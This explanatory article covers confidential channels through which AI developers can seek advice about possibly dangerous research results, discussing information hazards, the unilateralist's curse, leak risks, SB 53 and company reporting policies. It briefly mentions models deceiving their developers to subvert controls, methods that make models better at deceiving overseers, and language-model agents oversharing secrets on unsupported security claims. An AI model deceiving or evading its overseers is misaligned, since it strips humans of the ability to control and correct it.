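# Confidential consultation channels for AI developers who fear their research is dangerous

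## What is a confidential consultation channel?

A confidential consultation channel is a person or body that a researcher can ask, in confidence, whether a result is dangerous and what to do about it. Biology, classified research and software security have had such channels, or similar ones, for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) has only a few, and it is unclear whether these or the older channels could handle the results that AI research now produces.

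Suppose an engineer at a large AI company is looking for cheaper ways to teach models scientific troubleshooting, and one of her ideas works far better than she expected. After a training run that cost a few thousand dollars, a mid-sized model that used to fail a test of laboratory work with dangerous viruses scores as well as a specialist. She has broken no law or company rule. The company's safety policy covers models intended for release, and hers is an experimental model that nobody outside her team will use. She does not know whether the test result means much, whether the method would work on other models, or whether another laboratory has already found it.

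She could continue and perhaps learn that the effect is smaller than it looks, but she would be improving the method in the meantime. If she stopped and said nothing, someone else could still find the method, and nobody would have had time to prepare. Publishing would let other researchers check the result, but it would also make it available to everyone. Her manager is the obvious person to tell, but managers have deadlines and an interest in cheap training methods, and hers probably has no virologist to call. She could also ask an outsider, but she would have to trust that person with company secrets and possibly a recipe. A consultation channel is meant to make this last option safe enough to try.

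Her finding is probably an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm directly or enable someone else to cause it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), and several types in his classification apply to her case. Her code and training settings are a data hazard, because someone could copy and run them. The news that a cheap method exists is an idea hazard, because a competent team that heard it would know where to look. Drawing attention to a topic can also raise the risk, even when everything about it is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. So a carelessly worded request for advice can do part of the damage that publication would.

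Her method is also dual-use, meaning it could be used for good or for serious harm. The same troubleshooting skill would help a vaccine laboratory. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for routing news of dangerous AI abilities to the US government, notes that US regulations use the word more narrowly, for items with both commercial and military applications. The proposal takes its definition for AI abilities from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. That definition covers serious risks to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. The engineer therefore has no agreed standard to check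 her result against, and someone has to judge whether it is dangerous enough to count.

### How consultation differs from reporting and approval

Several established procedures look like consultation and would serve her badly. The table compares them in their usual forms.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What the finder reveals | Who decides afterwards | Allegation of wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
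| Consultation | The finder, by choice | As little as the question needs | Usually the finder | No |
| Whistleblowing | An insider, by choice | Evidence about an employer's conduct | An authority, or a manager with power to act | Usually |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The company, because the law requires it | An account of something that happened | The agency that receives the report | Not necessarily |
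| Peer review | A researcher who wants to publish | The whole manuscript | The editor | No |
| Ethics approval | A researcher who needs permission to begin | The whole study plan | The ethics board | No |

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, a worry may not be enough to protect an employee who reports it. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but the engineer has no violation to report. It also protects some staff who report a danger to the public when nobody has broken a rule, so a whistleblower in the legal sense need not always allege wrongdoing. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must come from a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. This protection covers only employees responsible for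 assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may have to decide whether a training engineer is one of them. She would also need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but she wants to ask somebody whether it does.

Incident reporting fits her even less well. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

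- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without permission, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

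A developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A newly found training method that is stored on a company server and is not hurting anyone is not on the list of reportable incidents.

Peer review comes too late, since reviewers normally see a finished manuscript, and they spend most of their effort checking whether it is right. Ethics approval comes early, but it protects the people being studied. In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on human subjects. The federal rule, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge from the risks they weigh. The engineer's training run has no human subjects, so a board would have no reason to review it, and if one did, it would have to disregard the risk that worries her.

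### Whose expertise a result calls for

Suppose instead that a routine test had shown the engineer that her company's next flagship model was already good at virus work. The danger would then be an ability found in a model, contained in one set of weights that the company can lock up. The most urgent questions would be whether the score reflects real skill and which safeguards would hold. Answering them would take people who design such tests, and virologists who know whether the tested tasks are the ones an attacker would get stuck on.

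In the first version of the case, she has a method that would create a dangerous ability. Locking up her scratch model achieves little, because the method may fit in a few paragraphs and may work on models that anyone can download. A virologist can judge how dangerous a model with this ability would be, but not whether the method would work on other models, how far its cost will fall, or how soon another team will discover it. She needs machine-learning researchers to answer those questions, and they are also the people best able to use the method.

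A model may also make a hazardous discovery while working on a legitimate problem, for instance a change that helps a virus spread or a flaw in a widely used cipher. Here knowledge of AI matters much less. A virologist or a cryptographer has to judge the discovery much as if a person had made it, and the people who can limit the damage are the ones who would have done so anyway. (A discovery of this sort may reveal something about the model's abilities as well, and then it raises two questions for two sets of experts.)

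The term "capability finding" covers both a dangerous ability in a model and a method that would create such an ability. A hazardous discovery counts as a capability finding only to the extent that it is evidence of what the model can do.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* presents two hypothetical cases that show how much the response depends on the subject. In one, a developer learns before release that its model is skilled at cyberattack, and the government and AI companies use that skill to defend critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biological design tool give it a meaningful boost in designing pathogens, and governments respond more slowly, tracking progress and developing countermeasures over time. The paper found that no government body was clearly responsible for some abilities specific to AI, such as deception or acting autonomously.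 In 2024, an engineer whose method made models better at deceiving their overseers would have had trouble working out whom a channel should alert.

### What a channel may do with the answer

Some channels can only advise, as research ethics consultation services do at hospitals and medical schools in North America. These services are a useful model, although they rarely deal with secrets like the engineer's. Researchers bring an ethical problem, and the consultants discuss it and recommend a course of action, which nobody has to follow. *Research ethics consultation*, an account of five years of such a service at a Japanese university hospital, distinguishes it from an ethics committee by noting that researchers can get advice at any point in a study, from planning to sharing the results.

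*Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (Taylor, Porter and colleagues, 2022) surveyed services in the United States and Canada and received answers from 43 that were formally running. Lead investigators were the most frequent users at 60% of them, which suggests that people in charge of research will ask for advice they aren't required to seek. They don't ask often, though, as almost two-thirds of the services had handled fewer than ten consultations in the previous year. Requests usually came through personal contact with a consultant. Only two services checked what happened to the research afterwards, so there is little evidence on whether the advice helps.

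Other bodies, such as ethics boards, can give or refuse permission for research. Biosafety committees, which review work with hazardous biological material at research institutions, can do the same for some experiments. If the engineer took her question to one of these bodies, she might lose the project.

A channel may also be able to pass a finding to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm from it, such as a software maker, a standards body or an agency. Software security has long used coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a problem first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The finder (the person or team with the possibly dangerous result) would report to a coordinator, a neutral body that sorts the reports and forwards the important ones. The engineer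 would get help that no adviser could give her, but would lose some control over who knows about her result.

A single body can hold several of these powers. She needs to know which ones before she says anything.

### The four jobs of a good channel

Whatever its powers, a channel that was any use to the engineer would have to do four things.

The channel would have to do four things. First, it would have to judge the hazard, which depends on whether the test score is real, whether the method is new, and how much it would help someone who meant harm. Second, it would have to advise the researcher on a pause, including what to stop and what would let her start again. Stopping could mean running no more experiments, not trying the method on a larger model, deleting the weights, or just not mentioning the result at the Monday meeting. Third, it would have to keep the method, her employer's confidential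 information and probably her name secret. Fourth, it would have to reach people who can act, whether inside her company, at rival companies or in government.

Telling the people who can act makes the secret harder to keep, because every defender who learns enough to help is one more person who could leak it. Secrecy also makes good judgement harder, because an expert who is given only a vague outline cannot give a precise opinion.

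### The requests for a channel, and the answers

People have been asking for something like this for years, many of them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where catastrophic risk is often discussed. LessWrong's index of posts on *Information Hazards* includes Vanessa Kosoy's "Needed: AI infohazard policy", from September 2020. In August 2022 the forum user harsimony (2022) asked more directly, in *How to disclose a new x-risk?*, whether there was any group to which people could disclose a newly identified existential or catastrophic risk so that it could alert the relevant experts.

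Joseph Bloom replied that he knew of no organisation or written guidance. He suggested approaching people who fund work on such risks, such as those at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or an expert with a record of caution, such as Kevin Esvelt. harsimony doubted that someone like Esvelt would answer a stranger, but others thought he would. Gregory Lewis wrote that he would far rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because the person who found it was too nervous to write. Lewis advised leaving the details out of the first message. Five months later, a member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team offered a contact form that accepted anonymous messages. The team member gave the same warning about details and promised to arrange something more secure if necessary.

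That is a fair answer for a worried biologist, since it provides a competent reader and a sensible first step, though it depends on the goodwill of a few busy people. The same staff member offered the same form to a user called "more better", who had no expertise and could not tell whether some troubling ideas were absurd or useful. Jeff Kaufman agreed that talking privately with an experienced person was much better than writing the worry up. He added that private talks do not scale very well, but doubted the field had that problem yet. Geoffrey Miller proposed asking very vague questions in public and narrowing them until an expert objected. That works only if an expert happens to read the thread in time, and each narrower question reveals a little more to everyone else.

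People gave different answers when the subject was AI. In *If I encounter a capabilities paper that kinda spooks me*, a LessWrong user asked what to do about a paper describing a powerful technique that ran on individual computers. The user had found it in a discussion group whose members, the user thought, would not hesitate to exploit it. Nathan Helm-Burger said that an organisation for this purpose was taking shape, and meanwhile pointed to a form addressed to an "AGI risk landscape watch team". Another reply was to go to a trusted confidant before doing anything. Seth Herd advised posting the paper on LessWrong, where safety-minded people would see it. The user mako yass suggested emailing the AI company Anthropic and, if nobody there showed signs of understanding, working down a list of friendly researchers. Another reply was that there seemed to be no good way to deal with the problem.

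The user later added a note saying that the paper had turned out to be unimportant, "again". One false alarm is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the work of a channel for AI might be reassuring people quickly and with authority, which none of the forum answers guaranteed.

Other requests were for things a confidant cannot supply. In *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, a blogger on AI safety wanted a platform for showing a risky post only to chosen readers, because they had no acceptable way to keep sending private links to prominent researchers. An October 2024 question, *Is there a known method to find others*, asked how Einstein, if he had foreseen the atomic bomb and decided to keep silent, could have found other physicists who had reached the same insight and were also keeping silent. The people running a central channel could at least notice when two people brought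 them the same secret.

All this comes from a small group of people who already worry about AI, so it is weak evidence of how many engineers at AI companies would use a channel. AIWI, which runs an anonymous expert-advice service called Third Opinion, reports that current and former insiders at leading AI developers repeatedly asked how to get an expert's view without revealing confidential information. AIWI has a service to promote, but the insiders' question is the same one the engineer has.

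In a reply to harsimony, the user ofer challenged the idea that telling people helps at all. Ofer argued that, for human-made risks, drawing attention to a technology can very easily increase its danger, which can be very hard to reduce. Even if researchers who learned of a risk did excellent work on it, companies racing one another could ignore them.

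## Why ask anyone before deciding what to do with a dangerous result?

The engineer has reason to ask someone about her training method because other people may have found it too. If each of them decides alone whether to release it, the one who worries least decides for all of them. But an adviser could leak the method, and she understands it better than anyone she might ask.

### The unilateralist's curse

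Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. None of the scientists is selfish, but everyone's judgement contains some error, and one person who is far too optimistic is enough to make the discovery public. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

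Suppose five researchers at different laboratories have each found the engineer's method, and publishing it would be worth −1 on some scale of benefit to the world. None of them knows this value. Each researcher's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each publishes if their estimate is above zero.

- One researcher alone publishes wrongly when her error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time.
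- All five stay silent only if all five avoid such an error. The chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one publishes with probability 58%.
- If they acted on the average of their estimates, most of the error would cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the decision would be wrong only 1.3% of the time.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but people who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five publishes falls to about 41%, because they are more often right or wrong together. The chance that their average misleads them rises to about 10%. The engineer could cut her risk of a wrong decision from 16% to 8% by averaging her estimate with that of one adviser whose errors were independent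 of hers, whereas averaging it with those of four colleagues would cut the risk only to 10% if all five people's errors were correlated at 0.5.

A developer may doubt that anyone else has her method, even if others do. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and realized this could cause an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to keep quiet but correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also each found weaknesses in encryption while working separately.

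The curse also occurs in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good. If publication were worth +1 and each of the five had a veto, they would block it 58% of the time. So a researcher who consults four people and gives up if anyone objects has only replaced a bias towards publishing with a bias against it.

### Pooling, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

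The most direct approach is for the people who found the result to pool information and talk. But they may not know who the others are, and if the result is an information hazard, sharing the details may be the act they disagree about. People also keep disagreeing after hearing all the same facts.

A researcher who can't talk to the others can still adjust her own estimate. Her decision matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, so she should consider what she could infer from their silence. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, the best rule for two people is to act only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four people the threshold is 1. To use this rule, she has to guess how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that most people could do this reasoning.

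*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, is more hopeful about researchers who decide alone, but its formulas suggest that consultation could still help a lot. Suppose 15 researchers each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If each acts on their own impression, a harmful paper is published 99% of the time. In the post's solution, fully rational researchers who like the paper publish it only about 15% of the time, because each considers that the others' silence may be a sign of harm. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is still published about 43% of the time, compared with less than 2% under a majority vote.

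The last remedy is to defer, which means researchers keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution or a vote decide what they do. In the five-person example, a group that followed a majority vote would publish wrongly about 3% of the time, and its members would only need to share a yes or a no. It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to publish leaves out the people the result would affect and anyone who dropped the research early because it looked dangerous. Deferring to national law can move the problem from researchers to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the rest. If no vote is possible, a researcher can imagine one and publish only if she thinks most of the others would agree, but she may overestimate how many people share her view.

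All these remedies work best when everyone adopts them. If the engineer consulted four independent advisers while the other four finders still decided alone, her risk of error would fall to 1.3%, but the chance that somebody published would fall only from 58% to 51%. A channel that all five used could reduce that chance much further.

It also matters whether later checks can catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing can catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Once the engineer's method is on the internet, there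 are no later stages of testing to catch its harmful effects.

### What asking costs

If the engineer tells k people and each independently leaks with probability q, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 20 people and a 2% chance each, that is 33%.

Nobody has good data on q. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The first two gave about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the third about 245 per million. Grimes chose assumptions that would make these rates low, such as that all 30,000 of the security agency's staff knew the secret. For the FBI, Grimes counted 500 people. If only the 28 hair examiners had known, the same calculation would give 0.4% per person per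 year, or about 8% a year for a group of 20. Assuming 2% per adviser is therefore cautious but not absurd. Insiders also had a reason to expose these secrets, because they concerned wrongdoing. An adviser has less reason to expose a dangerous training method, but more temptation to use it.

If an engineer's request for advice leaks, it can cause several of the harms Bostrom uses to classify information hazards. An attacker may grow stronger (an enemy hazard), or a rival company may obtain her employer's trade secret (an intellectual property hazard). The adviser may become a target because of what he or she now knows (a knowing-too-much hazard). Even a request that stays confidential can reveal something about the person who makes it (a signalling hazard). Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, and an engineer may fear that asking about catastrophe will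 make her look like a crank.

Asking is worthwhile when the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the expected loss from leaks and delay:

(e₀ − eₖ) × H > [1 − (1 − q)^k] × L + D

e₀ is her chance of deciding wrongly if she asks no one, and eₖ is her chance after asking k people. H is the harm of a wrong decision, L the harm of a leak, and D the harm of waiting for the answer. The table applies this to the earlier example, where publication is worth −1 and she acts on the average of her own and her advisers' estimates.

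| Advisers asked | Wrong publication, independent errors | Wrong publication, errors correlated at 0.5 | At least one leak, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 8% | 33% |

If a leak would do as much harm as publication, and waiting does no harm, she does best with two or three independent advisers. Her combined risk is then about 8%, half of what it would be if she decided alone. If her advisers think as she does, she does best with only one, and asking four is worse than asking nobody. The real values of q, H and L are unknown, but over a wide range of them the first good adviser helps far more than the tenth.

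The harm from delaying a release depends on who has to wait for it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of a dual-use AI model, starting from the observation that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state might steal the model or find a substitute, but volunteers who maintain software can't. In the paper's baseline scenario, sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders need about 1.43, so restriction delays defenders longer. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since it also arms opportunists who had no other route to the capability, and nobody can recall a published model.

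The baseline rates are illustrative, but they help estimate D. At those rates, an adversary has about an 8% chance of catching up during a month's pause and a 61% chance during a year's. The engineer would usually lose little by waiting a few weeks for advice, particularly if she stops improving the method in the meantime. If a channel took a year to answer, the harm from the delay could easily outweigh the value of the advice.

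### Advice on an idea the adviser hasn't seen

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Any request for advice on a secret raises the same difficulty. To judge how dangerous an engineer's method is, an adviser may have to learn it, and then one more person could use it.

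When an ordinary invention spreads freely, the inventor may lose but society may gain, and Arrow says that free distribution is efficient once the information exists. The spread of a hazardous invention is itself the harm. Arrow's remedy, property rights in the information, is also weaker here. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that confidentiality agreements often fail even in business because the injured party must discover the misuse, gather evidence, go to court and prove the damage. The engineer's employer might eventually win compensation, but others would still have the method.

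One of three partial ways round the paradox is to ask an abstract question. The engineer could ask what a careful person should do on finding a cheap way to give a mid-sized model specialist skill in virus work, without saying how her method does it. AIWI's Third Opinion relies on such questions. But Arrow noticed that buyers may judge information by the average past value of information of that kind. Similarly, an adviser who has heard many alarming descriptions of methods that came to nothing may reasonably assume that hers will too. An abstract question also still reveals an idea hazard.

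Another option is to disclose the result in stages. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, show that a seller can reveal part of an idea to signal what the rest is worth, though the buyer is then free to exploit that part. The engineer could show an adviser her test scores first, then describe the general type of method, and hand over the code only if the answer depends on it. She could also show a virologist only the scores and a machine-learning researcher only the method. But she has to choose the order carefully, because the first stage may contain the most dangerous fact.

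Finally, she can bind the adviser, or choose one with little to gain from misuse. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, suggest that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist can assess an idea's value and be less tempted to take it than a direct buyer. By that reasoning, a retired researcher is a safer choice than one at a rival laboratory, though perhaps less up to date.

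Stephenson, who works at an investment firm, and colleagues propose a stricter form of binding. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed so that nobody outside can see or alter what runs inside it. The inventor's agent reveals the full idea, and the buyer's agent evaluates it and makes an offer. If they agree, the system releases the idea and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes the whole exchange. An AI adviser set up this way could learn the engineer's method, give an opinion and then forget the method, which a human adviser couldn't do.

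Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers. This protects the secret only if its value is below a limit, which depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught, and the penalty they would face. If three would have to collude and each breach has a 50% chance of detection, the limit under their formula is 21 times the penalty. That may be enough for a trade secret, but it is hard to name a penalty large enough to protect the recipe for a weapon.

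The agents are also a weak point, because they may disclose about as much in response to an unsupported claim of security as they do when shown proof. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models an invention to sell and varied what they were told about the security of their surroundings. A second model scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no protected environment and 0.45 when it claimed, without evidence, that there was one. Adding a security certificate barely changed the average (0.47), and three of the ten models disclosed less after seeing it. A failed certificate cut the average to 0.09. The experiment used simulated certificates, and newer models may do better.

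### Objections to caution and secrecy

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that people who acted without permission have done a great deal of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It also argues that most people already defer too much and that a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and admit that a vote among people with his security clearance would probably have stopped him. They reply that a vote including outsiders might have gone the other way, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that scientists today win prizes for independence, so the old pressure to conform may no longer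 offset the curse.

The objection is strong against vetoes but much weaker against advice. Semmelweis would still have been free to wash his hands after consulting ten colleagues. The post itself says that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it describes well-meaning individuals as a minor part of that problem. One commenter's summary was "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Another warned that if most of a group takes its opinions from one guru, its agreement counts for little more than the guru's opinion. Consultation can also correct too much caution. If the sign in the five-person example is reversed, so that the result is useful instead of harmful, a researcher deciding alone would wrongly suppress it 16% of the time. Acting on the group's average estimate would cut that to 1.3%.

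Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, makes the fullest case against secrecy in AI safety, drawing on personal experience in the field. Beren argues that people who think they have a dangerous idea don't test it, show it to critics or search the literature properly, so they never learn that it is old or wrong. Beren was often told a supposedly dangerous idea in confidence and found that it had been public for years and had produced mixed results. An apparent gap in the literature is often a place where several PhD students failed and published nothing. Secrecy can also protect leaders from criticism, since they can claim that their reasons are too dangerous to share, or use the same excuse to silence a whistleblower.

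Much of this supports consultation, because someone who asks a competent adviser gets the criticism that secrecy would have prevented. But Beren doesn't think a circle of trusted insiders solves the problem, because they would soon be overloaded and would not produce most of the field's insights, which usually come from many people building on each other's work. That is a good reason not to confine ordinary research to the circle, but a weaker objection to a service that reviews a few worrying results and clears most of them to continue.

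Beren thinks people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions: it advances AI capabilities substantially, it works on real systems at scale, the field doesn't already know it, and it has no particular value for safety. Beren accepts that a new technique that made training a hundred times faster should generally stay secret. The engineer could search the literature to check whether her method is already known, but to check whether it works at scale, she would have to try it on larger models, which would make it more dangerous. She therefore needs advice before she has the evidence Beren asks for.

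Calling an idea hazardous can also inflate its importance. According to Beren, the claim makes its owner look both clever and responsible, and nobody can refute it without seeing the idea. Access to such secrets then becomes a sign of status inside organisations. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can attract the wrong readers, as the British government found when it tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller. Beren offers one person's observation, without numbers, but the incentive seems plausible. A channel could weaken that incentive by saying so when an idea is harmless or ten years old. It could also keep a dated record of each opinion and check it when another team published the same idea. Over time, these checks would show whose warnings had been worth raising.

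## Where can an AI developer ask for confidential advice today?

The engineer can ask a colleague, put an abstract question to outside experts through Third Opinion, or see a lawyer. Only a colleague is likely to be able to both see her method and understand it. Others at AI companies may be in a similar position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

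### Asking inside the company

An engineer can show the method to an authorised colleague without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the colleague may be able to rerun the test or reproduce the result. But it is hard for the engineer to know which colleague to ask.

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a scheme that named its chief executive, Connor Leahy, as the coordinator to whom staff could take their doubts. Every project was secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it. Staff could discuss a private project within agreed groups, such as the whole company, and a public one with anybody. Leahy had access to all the secret and private projects. Conjecture's examples of hazardous information included a new technique for training networks faster, which is close to what the engineer has, and even the fact that the company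 was interested in a technique already published.

Conjecture also said that an employee in a position much like hers, who suspected that a planned experiment might advance AI capabilities, should consider speaking privately to the project leader or the coordinator. They could then investigate the idea as a separate secret project, and make it public again if it turned out to be safe. Anyone could ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Private work could become public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the scheme.

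This was a real consultation channel, with a named adviser and a way to pause, but it had weaknesses. The adviser ran the company and also decided whether a leak had been deliberate, and a deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal. The scheme covered only information that would speed up the development of advanced AI, so an employee whose model had found a way to make a virus spread would have needed another channel. It was also designed for a small company. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people had a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 would do so was 21%.

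Anthropic has mentioned a formal information-hazard review for difficult decisions about publishing research. It treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. It has said little publicly about who conducts the review, or whether an engineer can ask for one before she has anything to publish.

More is known about how Anthropic's staff can report a breach of its rules on catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, they can report suspected noncompliance, by name or anonymously, to the officer responsible for the policy or to an executive who does not report to that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. This is closer to consultation, since an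 employee can ask before accusing anybody, but the inquiries are about policy violations, not about whether a developer's own research is dangerous. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, which is a poor place to describe a dangerous method.

OpenAI's rules fit her worry better. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns, including emerging risks from new model capabilities, and staff can raise these concerns without alleging wrongdoing. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss them first in the ordinary course of their work. Anyone unsure how to raise a concern, or uncomfortable doing so, can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line through which the team can reply. Compliance reviews the concern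 with relevant experts and can pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

This review, however, is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That would help the engineer if her manager had ignored her, but she might not get an opinion on how dangerous the method is. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 calendar days of the report. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended.

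In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. But AIWI found no appeal process, and could not tell whether the experts would be insiders or how independent Compliance was of the lawyers and executives. It also reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy at that time. Staff at those companies may still have an internal channel. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous channel, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Internal channels can still fail because nobody uses them, and AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many insiders don't know about theirs or don't trust it.

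A company can also bring in outside experts. When Anthropic sends one of its risk reports for external review, the reviewers see nearly everything but must keep confidential information secret. If the engineer's managers agreed, her company could hire a virologist on similar terms to examine her model's actual answers. She can't arrange this alone, because the secrets belong to her employer.

### Third Opinion

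If she doesn't want to ask anyone at work, the service designed for her is Third Opinion. AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative), a non-profit project founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblowers' association, offers it free of charge. AIWI describes the process in detail:

1. The engineer submits a question through a form that she can reach only over Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. AIWI doesn't store email addresses, so she receives login details and has to keep checking for replies.
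2. AIWI arranges an anonymous call, without cameras or real names, and helps her reword the question. It must not identify her or her employer, but it should be specific enough to get a useful answer.
3. They decide together what sort of expert to approach. AIWI has no standing panel and recruits people for each question, including any she suggests. The experts must be independent of her organisation, and they must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
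4. AIWI passes on their answers and relays any follow-up questions, which can take several weeks.
5. She decides what to do. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity at the latest, and promises never to act on a question without her consent.

AIWI illustrates this with an invented employee, Tom, whose laboratory doesn't publish its test results. Tom first asks whether it should. After the call, the question is how any laboratory should decide whether to publish such results, and what the leading ones have done. Two researchers Tom already knew of and a third AIWI found answer over three weeks. Tom then applies their criteria to his own employer.

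This works because Tom already knows the relevant facts and needs only a standard to judge them by. The engineer, however, lacks some of the facts. She could ask how large a jump in a virology score should make a developer pause, or what checks would show that the jump was real, and compare the answers with her own results. But Third Opinion forbids sharing confidential information, so no expert could read the model's answers to see whether it had memorised the test, or study the method to estimate whether it would work on a larger model.

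The experts' terms are a further problem for hazardous ideas. Experts must not share the question or reveal that they received it, but they may let it inform their own research and publications. AIWI argues that no other promise would be realistic, since anyone qualified to answer is probably already working on something similar. This is reasonable for questions about exit agreements or publication policy. But if the question describes a dangerous training method, an expert who found it interesting could start the research that the engineer hoped to delay. It would be safer for her to ask how dangerous the resulting skill would be, without describing how a model might acquire it.

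She might also wonder whether the service is meant for her, because one item on its checklist is whether the concern relates to an organisation acting against the public interest, and her employer hasn't done so. But AIWI lists unintended model capabilities, sudden jumps in capability and dual-use research among its topics, and encourages people who are unsure to submit their question anyway.

AIWI says it can't guarantee anonymity. It advises people to avoid work computers, to connect from a public network they don't regularly use, and to disguise their writing style by rewording the question with a language model running on their own machine. Its founders have acknowledged that a court could conceivably force them to hand over conversations they had not yet deleted. A colleague who saw a very specific question might also guess who wrote it.

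AIWI's description of the service doesn't cover how many people have used it, how many questions were matched with an expert, or whether the answers changed anyone's plans. The service is carefully designed, but there is little evidence of how well it works.

### Private advisers and lawyers

Some people have offered advice under their own names. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch followed what AI companies were doing about safety, announced an experimental service for employees of those companies. He offered to talk with them about their companies' safety practices and commitments, and to put anyone who knew of wrongdoing in touch with people who could help.

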